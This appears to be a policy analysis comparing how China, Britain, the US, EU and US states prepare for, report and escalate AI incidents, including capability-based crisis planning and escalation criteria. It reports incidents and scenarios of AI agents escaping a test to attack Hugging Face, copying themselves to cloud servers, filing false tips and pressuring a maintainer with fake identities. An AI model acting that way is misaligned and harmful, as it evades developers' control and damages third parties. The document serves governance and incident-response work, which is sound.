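| Preparedness | Form a response team, write plans for each type and level of incident, set escalation procedures, train staff and run drills; maintain keyword libraries and a database of known risks |
| Monitoring and early warning | Watch the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and the system's traffic in real time, with automatic alerts |
| Response | Grade the incident, activate the plan, notify regulators, investigate, suspend the service or retrain the model if necessary, and test the service before restoring it |
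| Review and improvement | Audit the response, run further exercises, and update manuals and training |

Most of this would be useful in any AI emergency. A provider that already has a response team, a contact at the regulator and a rehearsed way to suspend its service will act faster than one that has to arrange these during the emergency. But Concordia found that the guide mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and leaves out loss of control and other dangerous kinds of misuse.

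The severity criteria also fit control incidents badly. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did, the developer's own service might lose no data or money. The incident could then qualify for a high severity level only through its harm to society, which the developer may be unable to see.

Such an attack might fall outside the guide, because an unreleased research model is not yet a service. According to Concordia's summary of a *Science* article by Chinese legal and industry experts, China's AI rules focus on service providers and include exemptions for research and for the open release of models. The EU's research exemption raises the same problem.

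The TC260 guide gives companies real work to do on data leaks and hacking, so the title of Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) is only partly fair in making it sound like an instrument of censorship. But keyword libraries, which filter what a model may write, will not help anyone find an agent that has taken over a server.

### Reporting cybersecurity incidents

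China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents are binding and set much shorter reporting deadlines than the AI laws in the United States and the EU. Under CAC measures in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report a significant incident, and most other network operators have four. A company that offers an AI service online is a network operator, so it would have to report a serious attack on its systems within hours of learning about it.

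The measures concern damage to networks, systems and data, so they miss some control incidents. Anthropic's model did not damage any computer system when it filed visa applications, and a Chinese company whose model did something similar would probably not have to report it.

Leaked or stolen data may also bring in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, an emergency plan for data security in the industries it regulates, applies to incidents inside China and has its own four grades. An AI company with a serious leak could therefore have to deal with two authorities, though China has a command structure above both, which the EU's separate regulators lack.

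Lawmakers added an article on AI when they revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. Under the article, the state is to support research, improve risk monitoring and strengthen security oversight, but Concordia concludes that it creates no binding obligations for developers.

### The response to OpenClaw and other events of 2026

In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues describe how the authorities reacted. In February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that misleading instructions, poor configuration or an attacker taking control could cause the agent to take unauthorised actions. In March the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, warned that OpenClaw might misunderstand a user and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted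 its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told organisations to monitor their agents and shut them down as soon as they behaved abnormally.

That response was quick and sensible, and it reached many organisations. The case was also easy, because officials knew which product worried them and could give orders to their own staff. Nobody had to find an unidentified agent or stop one that was already attacking other people's computers.

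By September, officials were discussing more serious risks. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development may go beyond what humans can predict and control. The framework also has an annex on managing the risks of agents. AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) attributes the change in Beijing's thinking to the hacking ability of the best models. The same month, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for quickly building a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His appeal suggests he does not think such a system exists yet.

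Legislation has moved more slowly. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* briefings were still covering experts' drafts of an AI law in October 2026. The Supreme People's Court has, however, issued an opinion on liability. According to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the provider of a generative AI service is liable for harm only if it is at fault. The official commentary adds that developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. This division of responsibility is reasonable, but it gives Chinese companies the same reason as American ones to be guarded about their mistakes in incident reports.

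The national plan requires the bodies that write emergency plans to schedule regular drills, and those that don't can be penalized. No national AI drill appears to have been publicly reported in 2026. Officials may have held one in private, but foreign governments cannot count on China's capacity to respond without seeing evidence of it.

### Setting thresholds in advance

Zhang and colleagues argue that China's rules concentrate on product release and neglect the development before it. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must register its model and pass a security assessment before launch. The current standard covers 31 risks, including harmful content, discrimination and unfair commercial behaviour. A February 2024 draft had also asked providers to pay attention to self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons, but China still does not require tests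 for these dangerous capabilities.

Voluntary commitments have not made up for this. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote. Five of the other 17 signatories had not published theirs either. An earlier Concordia survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

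The proposed remedy is a frontier safety policy, in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a dangerous capability. For example, a company could commit to testing whether its model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and to withholding the model if it does. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require both such a policy and tests for catastrophic risks as conditions of registration. The policy would have to set several thresholds beyond the model's current abilities. China could build on a framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published in 2025, which has "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

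Chinese emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Frontier safety policies mostly serve the first two, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. For response, they suggest suspending public and internal access to a dangerous model and having computing providers cut off the hardware that a self-copying model would need to spread. For recovery, they suggest investigations that do not assign blame. These suggestions are much less developed than the plan for registration, so the paper offers little help to officials once an emergency has started.

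Prevention is unusually valuable in China, however, because many of its leading developers publish their model weights. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that these developers promote open models partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and adapt them. Nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release may be the last point when an order from Beijing would work.

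The proposal's main weakness is that it relies on registration, which happens shortly before a public launch. An unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and a similar Chinese model could cause an incident months before anyone had to register it. To close that gap, regulators would need to apply the policy from the start of a large training run and enforce it. In an introduction to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the American think tank CSET doubts that China can enforce even the stricter parts of the existing standard while its companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

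### Central command and censorship

The greatest advantage of China's system is containment. The national plan lets the authorities close areas, suspend business and requisition property, and the state owns the main telecommunications carriers. If a dangerous agent were running in a Chinese data centre, a national command body could probably have the centre's power or network connection cut within hours. Neither the European Commission nor the White House has a comparable chain of command for AI. Such speed is also risky, because a mistaken order could shut down hospitals and payment systems, and few people in China could challenge it in time.

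A fast decision is also of little use if the report arrives late. The plan forbids officials to delay, falsify, conceal or omit reports, or to obstruct urgent ones. China has had such a ban since at least 2007, but it did not prevent the reporting failures at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. Local officials still have a motive to hide bad news because the plan holds them responsible for how they handle an emergency.

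Censorship does not necessarily stop companies from reporting to the CAC privately, and the central leadership has good reason to want those reports. It probably does more to suppress information from outsiders. In 2026 the public first learned of several of the OpenAI incidents from a victim, independent researchers and journalists. A Chinese researcher who publicly accused a major company's agents of attacking hospitals could be accused of spreading rumours. The plan tells the public to report emergencies, by calling the police if necessary, but a police operator may not recognise an AI incident from a caller's description.

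The plan also normally calls for a first press conference within 24 hours, which would be quick by the standards of the 2026 incidents. In a national emergency, the party's propaganda department would help decide what to release. Other governments would therefore need their own way to contact the Chinese authorities, such as the incident channel that China and the United States announced in September 2026.

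## United Kingdom: planning for incidents that risk registers leave out

China put AI on a list of dangers that officials must monitor. British officials rank the dangers on their own national list by likelihood and impact, but nobody knows how likely a severe AI incident is. In October 2026 the government announced separate work on AI incidents. Little of it is law yet, and AISI, the public body that knows the models best, cannot give orders to the companies that build them.

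### How Britain ranks its risks

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates British ministries, produces a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version called the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials describe a reasonable worst case, estimate its likelihood and score the damage it would do. Ministries use the results to help decide what to prepare for.

This method suits floods, because decades of river records show roughly how often a town floods. There are no such records for a model that escapes its developer's control. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks assessed as less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. The paper's sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, but since 2023 the public register has assessed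 accidents over five years, while still assessing malicious acts over two.

The time limit probably matters less than the need to estimate a probability. In July 2024, a two-year horizon would just have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but an official would have had to foresee the attack and estimate how likely it was. Some forecasts now put the likelihood of severe AI risks well above 1 in 100,000 a year, so the likelihood limit excludes these risks only if officials reject those forecasts. But experts disagree widely about how AI will develop, and an official who can't defend any particular estimate may find it easier to leave the risk out.

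The register treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that makes other dangers worse, rather than an acute risk, which could cause an emergency on a particular day. This is reasonable for deepfakes or job losses, but it gives officials much less reason to decide whom they would call if an AI agent escaped human control.

Even a high ranking does not guarantee good preparation. Pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, so Britain had planned for a pandemic before Covid-19 arrived. But the plans were for influenza and did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without having symptoms.

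### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that defence planners have used for decades. A country that doesn't know whom it will fight next can still work out that it will need to move troops, protect its ports and treat the wounded. For AI, planners would imagine many different crises and ask what the government would need to be able to do in each, without deciding which crisis is most likely.

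The researchers, in a programme run by Arcadia Impact, began with four classes of danger: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They divided each class using three yes-or-no questions. For loss of control, these were whether a few actors or many had the dangerous capability, whether the harm was tangible, and whether AI had begun to improve itself. This gave eight combinations per class, and they looked for a scenario to fit each one. If several fitted, they preferred the more severe.

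The grid is meant to stop planners from filling their list with variations on a danger they already fear. The US government once based a list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism. A full grid for AI would have 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the number collected as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The researchers then listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". They rate a capability against a scenario by asking:

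- whether the scenario calls for it
- whether a competent government could improvise it in time
- whether the response would fail without it
- how much it would help, on a three-point scale
- how much harm its use would do to others, on a three-point scale.

A government chooses a rule for which capabilities count, rather than adding the answers into a total score, because a total could hide that a capability that works well also does terrible damage. A cautious government might count only capabilities that help without harming third parties, while another might count only those that change the outcome of the crisis.

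### A model that copies itself to the cloud

As a brief illustration, Mengesha and colleagues describe an unreleased frontier model copying itself to rented cloud servers. The scenario also works well as a test of the method. Suppose the developer is American and the servers are in a British data centre.

The method divides the scenario into moments and looks for the earliest one at which the government could use each capability. For that, the need must have arisen, a government with the capability must know to use it, and the capability must be able to reach its target. Containment, for example, isn't needed before the escape. Once the copy is running, the need exists, but the government doesn't know about it. Containment becomes possible only after the developer or the cloud company notices something and tells an official, and only if the government can reach the servers.

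| Moment | Capability needed | Britain's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is testing the model | Check the model's abilities and the developer's safeguards | AISI can do this if the developer agrees |
| The copy starts running | Detect unusual use of computing power | Depends on the cloud company and the developer |
| Someone raises the alarm | Put one body in charge and call in specialists | Officials are still working out the response |
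| The copy is still running | Stop the servers and preserve the evidence | The cloud company can do this; the government's powers are weak |
| Copies may exist abroad | Act jointly with other governments | Depends on foreign governments and companies |
| The servers are off | Look for remaining copies and repair damaged systems | AISI and the cyber authorities can advise, but need the developer's evidence |

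The cloud company would probably suspend the account after a phone call from the developer. A legal order would not count as indispensable under the paper's criteria, because voluntary cooperation is a realistic substitute. Nothing can substitute for knowing about the escape. Legal powers become important if the company disputes the evidence, or if stopping the copy means cutting off other customers.

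Ministers' one general power for such a case is to make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which they can do when an event threatens serious damage and existing law is not enough. The regulations last up to 30 days, and lapse sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven. The government did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and it would be poorly suited to getting one customer's servers switched off.

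The ratings would also change as the scenario developed. Suspending one account is very effective and nearly harmless while only one copy exists. If the model had already spread through the data centre, cutting the building's power might be the only sure way to stop it there, but that could also make a hospital's records unavailable. If copies were running in five other countries, neither measure would stop them all.

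### What the pilot found

The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and judged that 12 of the 13 generally needed advance preparation. The gap between what the scenarios called for and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. This makes sense, since Britain already has epidemiologists and cyber response teams but nobody whose regular job is to regain control of an AI model.

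Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. Mengesha and colleagues infer that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". That seems too strong, because it depends on the researchers' own judgements about which capabilities had no substitute, and AISI stopped its own agents in July without a monitor designed for the job.

The researchers' more useful finding is that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. They argue that a government could therefore start on both before settling how much risk it will accept. However, most of the rules count any capability that is at least partly effective, so similar rankings are unsurprising. When the researchers counted only decisive capabilities, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed AI systems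 in 32%, the highest share. Coordination helps in nearly every crisis, but responders also need to be able to shut down the AI system.

The paper recommends choosing a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking the government's working relationships with developers, cloud companies and allied regulators. Both steps take few resources, and neither depends on the exact ratings.

The ratings rest on too little evidence to guide a budget. The researchers chose the scenarios and did the scoring themselves, and rating all 65 capabilities against all 28 scenarios would take 1,820 judgements per person. The method also identifies only the capabilities a government needs. It does not cover which of them Britain already has or the point at which officials should act.

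Britain could do this work properly through the Cabinet Office's National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 tested all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues describe the assessment as the only current way the government could prepare for an acute AI crisis. Officials could test those capabilities against the cloud scenario without first agreeing on how likely it is.

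### The measures of October 2026

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced a set of measures on AI risk. His written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), promised to "establish a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving agentic AI". The Cabinet Office's press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), is more cautious, describing work by AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, to "look at" how the country should respond to incidents involving agents. It also says that such an incident could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed for.

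The preventive part has produced the most results. Two pilots that used frontier AI to search government systems had already helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. Fixing them should leave fewer openings for an AI agent or a criminal, but it does not help anyone stop an agent that has already found one.

The government is relying on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for incident reporting. It would require operators of essential services such as hospitals, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend cyber rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. As introduced in November 2025, the Bill would also let ministers direct regulated organisations to act against a threat to national security. That power could apply to the data centre in the cloud scenario. But on 30 November the government was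 still promising to pass the Bill, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

The 24-hour duty applies to the organisations under attack, but not to a developer whose agent caused the damage. The October measures therefore include looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. If the final rules cover only cybersecurity, they will miss incidents like the false police tip in Philadelphia.

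| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reporting serious cyberattacks within 24 hours | In a Bill that Parliament had not passed by 30 November |
| Finding out how AI cybersecurity incidents happened | Amendment tabled; needs secondary legislation and consultation |
| Reporting serious AI incidents and near misses | Government is considering how to do it |
| Responding to incidents involving agents | NCSC and AISI are working on it |
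| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | Leading wider work on AI |
| AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by the Prime Minister | Announced on 30 November |

The government has not settled important details of the reporting rules. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, that much would depend on which organisations the rules cover and how they define "frontier" and "incident". She also argued that mandatory reporting will have little effect unless companies monitor their agents while the agents are running. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false tip in Philadelphia, which supports her argument.

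Smith (2026), in the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that the amendment's new clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Britain needs some power of this kind because most of the developers it worries about are American, but it would be hard to enforce abroad. Ministers could threaten a company's British business, but they could not send an inspector into an office in San Francisco without the company's consent or help from the US government.

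Telecompaper reports that the government wants the same package to narrow information sharing abroad to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That protects sensitive reports from hostile governments but leaves out Japan, South Korea and Singapore. If an AI agent were attacking British hospitals from servers in Singapore, officials might need another legal route to tell Singapore what they knew.

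A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November exposed a more basic omission, which is that the Bill does not clearly cover government services. The government has promised only an amendment committing it to review whether to include them. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said the attack's speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. He told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

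It is also unclear who would take charge of an AI emergency. AISI belonged to the science and technology department until the government disbanded that department in July. The decision drew an urgent question in Parliament (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). Narayan now leads on AI policy, the security minister runs a programme on cyber defence, and the culture and digital department works with the NCSC and AISI on incidents involving agents. The Prime Minister's taskforce and new committee could settle disputes among them, but it would be better if they decided now who leads, before an emergency happens.

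The power to shut down a dangerous system is also missing from the October press release. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had warned in September 2025 about the government's lack of powers, and a year later members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers, including a "kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). In December the Institute for Government, a think tank, still treated readiness as unfinished in *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*.

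### What AISI could do in an emergency

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech launching the October measures, Narayan (2026) compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without enforcement. He presented AISI, which has more than 100 technical experts, as the same kind of institution. However, AISI needs developers' permission to test their models, whereas the factory inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's consent.

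That access can disappear for political reasons. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models. By October AISI had resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If an emergency had happened during the block, British officials would have had to rely on the developer's description of a model their own experts had never tested.

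With access, AISI could help a great deal in the first few hours. Its staff know how agents behave when they cheat on tests or try to evade restrictions. In a case like the Hugging Face attack, they might recognise that the intruders were agents in a badly contained test while other officials were still looking for a foreign intelligence service. They could read the developer's logs and advise whether revoking an agent's credentials would be enough or whether the agent might have prepared another way in.

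AISI would be just as useful when the developer wanted to restart the system. It could replay the incident with the repaired model, as it did after its own July incident, and check whether the dangerous behaviour returned. A health minister deciding whether to reconnect hospitals would then have evidence from someone other than the company that caused the problem.

The NCSC is better suited to receiving the first report and warning the operators of threatened networks. It already handles cyber incidents around the clock, and in December it assessed a newly discovered weakness in cryptography after a briefing from the US government. But the NCSC is not a regulator, and neither body can order a developer to stop a model or hand over its logs. They would have to ask the company to do so, or ask ministers to use any powers Parliament had given them.

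AISI and each major developer could fix some of this weakness without legislation by agreeing in advance on who answers the phone at night, which logs the company would share, and how British experts would get secure access to an unreleased model. Such an agreement would help most in the cloud scenario, because AISI might never have tested the model that escaped. A company could still break the agreement, but it would have to do so knowingly, while talking to the government during an emergency.

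AISI can also warn ministers before an incident occurs. On 29 November it wrote to Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it remained "highly uncertain". It added that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham published the letter the next day and called for developers to report incidents rapidly and accept independent checks, possibly by experts working inside their labs.

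Liam Byrne, an MP whose committee had recently reported on AI safety, asked whether the companies would go along with this. He said that Anthropic had just redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that people in the industry, including at Anthropic, were worried and wanted governments to intervene. They may well mean it, but a company can ask an expert who works in its laboratory by invitation to leave, and it would have most reason to do so just after something had gone wrong.

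## How the national systems compare and which incidents they would miss

The US federal government asks AI companies to report incidents but cannot make them do so. California, the EU and China have binding rules, New York's take effect in January 2027, and Britain is still writing its own. In early December 2026 the six systems compared as follows:

| System | What to report | Who reports, and to whom | How fast | Near misses | Binding | What the authorities can order |
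|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal guidance | Control incidents | Organisations training or testing AI agents, to NIST, the NSA and CISA | No fixed deadline; the White House wants reports "immediately" | Yes | No | Nothing |
| California (SB 53) | Critical safety incidents, most of which require an injury or other harm | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk | No, except some deception of the developer | Yes | Fines through the courts, but no shutdown |
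| New York (RAISE Act) | Much the same as California | Frontier developers, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Mostly no | From 1 January 2027 | Fines through the courts, but no shutdown |
| EU (AI Act, Article 55) | Serious incidents | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code | Not on their own | Yes | Information, access to the model, restriction or withdrawal in the EU, fines |
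| China (cybersecurity rules and national emergency plan) | Cybersecurity incidents | Network operators, to cyberspace, police or sector authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Partly: officials must pass on events that could become serious | Yes | In an emergency, suspension of businesses and seizure of property |
| UK | Nothing specific to AI yet; a Bill covers serious cyberattacks | Operators of essential services, to their regulator and the NCSC | 24 hours under the Bill | Under consideration | Not yet | Little yet; the Bill would let ministers direct regulated organisations |

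The deadlines range from one hour to 15 days, but this difference matters less than it seems because most start only when a company notices an incident. Anthropic, for example, took more than two months to notice the false police tip.

It matters much more whether a company has to report before anyone gets hurt. The US federal system has the broadest definition, but it is the only one that is voluntary. Its definition of a control incident seems to fit all the cases of 2026. It covers the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, which happened outside any hacking test, because NIST, NSA and CISA include agents in ordinary use. California officials decided that the attack on Hugging Face was not reportable, so the visa applications and the police tip would certainly not have been. The EU's AI Office heard about the Hugging Face attack but not about several milder incidents.

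The US government also relied on voluntary reports for ordinary cyberattacks until major incidents such as SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. According to SC Media, the mandatory reporting rule that followed was meant to give the government a clearer picture of the threats.

The systems also differ in who has to report. California, New York and the EU's AI Act put the duty on the developer, while China's cybersecurity rules and the British Bill put it on the organisation whose network is under attack. Either report alone may give an authority only part of the information it needs. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to tell whose AI agent is acting, and rules on which data developers must keep. Both would make it easier for an authority to match a victim's report with a developer's.

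Neither approach works well for agents that people build from downloaded models, which is why Matias and Zhang want independent reporting.

Only China and the EU have much power to order action after an incident is reported, and the EU's powers were designed for products on sale. The wording of the reporting thresholds deserves the closest attention, because authorities cannot act on incidents they never hear about.

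### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tested whether escalation rules catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They compared their own set of criteria with the laws as those stood in April 2026, before the summer's incidents. To build the criteria, they collected 27 possible factors from AI rules, incident databases and older regimes in fields such as health and finance, and reduced them to eight questions, which an official would work through in order:

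1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the official about that?
2. Do existing rules exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones, so that officials should assess them together?
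5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a fault affecting other systems or countries?

Of the three possible results, "escalate" means governments need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. A yes to the third question leads straight to escalation, even if nobody has found any harm. Severe harm that one country cannot contain alone also leads to escalation. A revealing near miss leads to an alert.

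The researchers left out the attacker's intent because officials can rarely determine it in the first hours and it does not change whether countries need to cooperate. The attack on Hugging Face supports that decision. Nobody knew who was behind it for several days, and the agents' real motive would have been a poor basis for judging how dangerous they were.

They then applied the questions to ten documented incidents, much as officials do in a tabletop exercise. For each incident, they asked whether the criteria would have led to escalation, at which question, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected or whether anyone had the developer's data, to see when the result would change.

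| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
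| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison; nobody confirmed that AI had helped | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user's violent conversations before that user carried out a school shooting | Discard |
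| Russian military intelligence funded fake news that AI had written | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

Most of these results are sensible. The case of the coding agent that attacked a maintainer closely resembles the British incident of July, when a model under test used fake identities to pressure another maintainer to accept malicious code. An alert would have been the right response to both, because other developers needed to know about the behaviour but no country needed help to stop it.

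The ricin case is less reassuring. Gomez and colleagues discarded it because the suspect already knew some toxicology and AI's role was unconfirmed. Their decision was fair given the facts, but it shows the danger of asking first whether AI was a cause, a question most of the victims in 2026 could not have answered. An authority that used these criteria should keep a serious case open when AI's role is unknown, and ask developers whether their models were involved.

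The attack on Hugging Face would also have been hard to classify. If an agent's escape from a sealed test counts as losing control of the model, officials would have to escalate the incident internationally at once under the third question. If it doesn't, because OpenAI could still switch the agents off once it noticed them, the result would be an alert, since the damage was probably too small for level 4. Two careful officials could reach different answers unless "loss of developer control" were defined more precisely.

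### Why the rules miss incidents

According to Gomez and colleagues, an official can apply a threshold only if somebody has the data to detect the incident and there are agreed definitions of what counts as an incident, which kinds of harm matter and how to score them. The researchers describe data, definitions and triggers as three layers, and a gap in one stops whatever depends on it from working. For instance, if no category exists for psychological distress, nobody can score it, and a rule based on that score will never apply.

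Data sharing is weak even among the companies that know most. Several frontier developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how they use the agreement. Better sharing would help an authority spot the same fault at two companies. It would not have exposed the Russian campaigns, which left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found those campaigns.

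Gomez and colleagues conclude that governments need definitions and data before triggers can work. This is true for psychological harm, but not for every incident. A developer that discovers its weights have been stolen already has the data, and it can recognise the theft without a scale of harm. Governments could adopt the short list in the third question now and work on the rest later.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's plain summary of the research, identifies three design faults in existing rules. Some rules require confirmed harm, some assess each incident separately, and some use legal tests that nobody can apply quickly. The full paper adds the problem of continuous harm that never becomes a single event.

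#### Rules that require confirmed harm

Suppose someone copies the weights of a developer's best model to an outside server over a weekend. The developer's engineers know by Tuesday what the thief took. The thief removes the model's safeguards and runs it on private machines, then uses it four months later to break into hospital networks in two other countries. Patients are injured when equipment fails. The hospitals notice that the attack is unusually fast, but they find nothing on their systems that identifies the model behind it. The developer can't see the attack because the stolen copy isn't running on its computers.

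Under SB 53, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Nobody knows about both the theft and the injuries, so the incident might never be reported, and shortening California's 15-day deadline to one hour would not change that.

A developer that had signed the EU's Code would have to report the theft within five days. The US guidance would treat it as an ordinary cybersecurity matter, because an incident counts as a control incident only if an AI agent acts without instructions. The guidance would apply if an agent had copied out its own weights. In China, the theft would probably count as a cybersecurity incident, which the company would have to report within hours.

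An early report would give governments four months to prepare, though it would not bring the weights back. They could ask cloud companies to watch for the model, have the developer test which attacks the model could carry out, and warn hospitals to fix the weaknesses it would be likely to exploit. Health law has a precedent for such a rule, since countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

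Some model thefts are more serious than others. Gomez and colleagues would escalate an incident before harm is confirmed only if severe harm is likely, and the theft of a small model hardly matters if anyone can download an equally capable one. California's law already covers only models above a certain size, so the state could drop the requirement that a theft cause injury without having to handle trivial cases.

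#### Incidents that are serious only together

Grok's images show that many lesser harms can add up to a severe one. The same could happen with agents. If a faulty update caused an accounting agent to delete the records of 200 small firms, the problem would be minor for each firm but significant for the country. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the damage done in "a single incident" and has no rule for adding incidents together. The EU's AI Act mentions harm that spreads at scale but does not explain how to look for a pattern.

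Europe's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. An AI rule could require the same, though it would work best if one authority received reports from every developer. Otherwise two companies could report related incidents to different authorities, and the connection could be missed.

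#### Thresholds that nobody can check in time

Under the EU's AI Act, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights is a serious incident. To apply this test, a company would need to list every relevant obligation, define what would breach each one, and identify signs of a breach that its engineers could observe. Few engineers could do this in the first days of an emergency.

California's numerical thresholds for a catastrophic risk are easy to check but very high. For example, according to Gomez and colleagues, a data breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would not meet them.

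DORA's thresholds lie between the two. They include affecting more than 10% of a firm's users or 100,000 clients, lasting longer than 24 hours, reaching at least two EU countries and costing more than €100,000. A company can check these from its own records. They would suit an incident in which an agent disrupted a payment service, but not one in which an agent quietly escaped from a test, since the escape may not affect any clients.

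#### Harm with no beginning or end

Some harm never occurs as a distinct incident. OpenAI has estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If that rate were enough to trigger an escalation, escalations would be constant, but if it were not, nobody would ever report the harm.

Banks' approach to fraud might also work for AI harms. Banks expect some losses, set a normal level and react when losses rise above it. Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI developers do the same and report abnormal changes in how common or severe a harm is. This would require continuous monitoring and common definitions, neither of which exists. OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic measures how far conversations might "disempower" a user, so the companies' figures can't be compared. There is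 also no agreed baseline, so each developer in effect chooses its own.

### What a test on ten cases can show

A single missed incident proves that a rule has a gap, so ten cases are enough to support the main finding, which anyone can check against the text of SB 53. The test cannot measure how often such gaps matter, because the researchers chose the incidents to cover different dangers, not to be a representative sample. The number of independent cases is also slightly lower than ten, because the last two both concern Russian disinformation and share an entry in the AI Incident Database.

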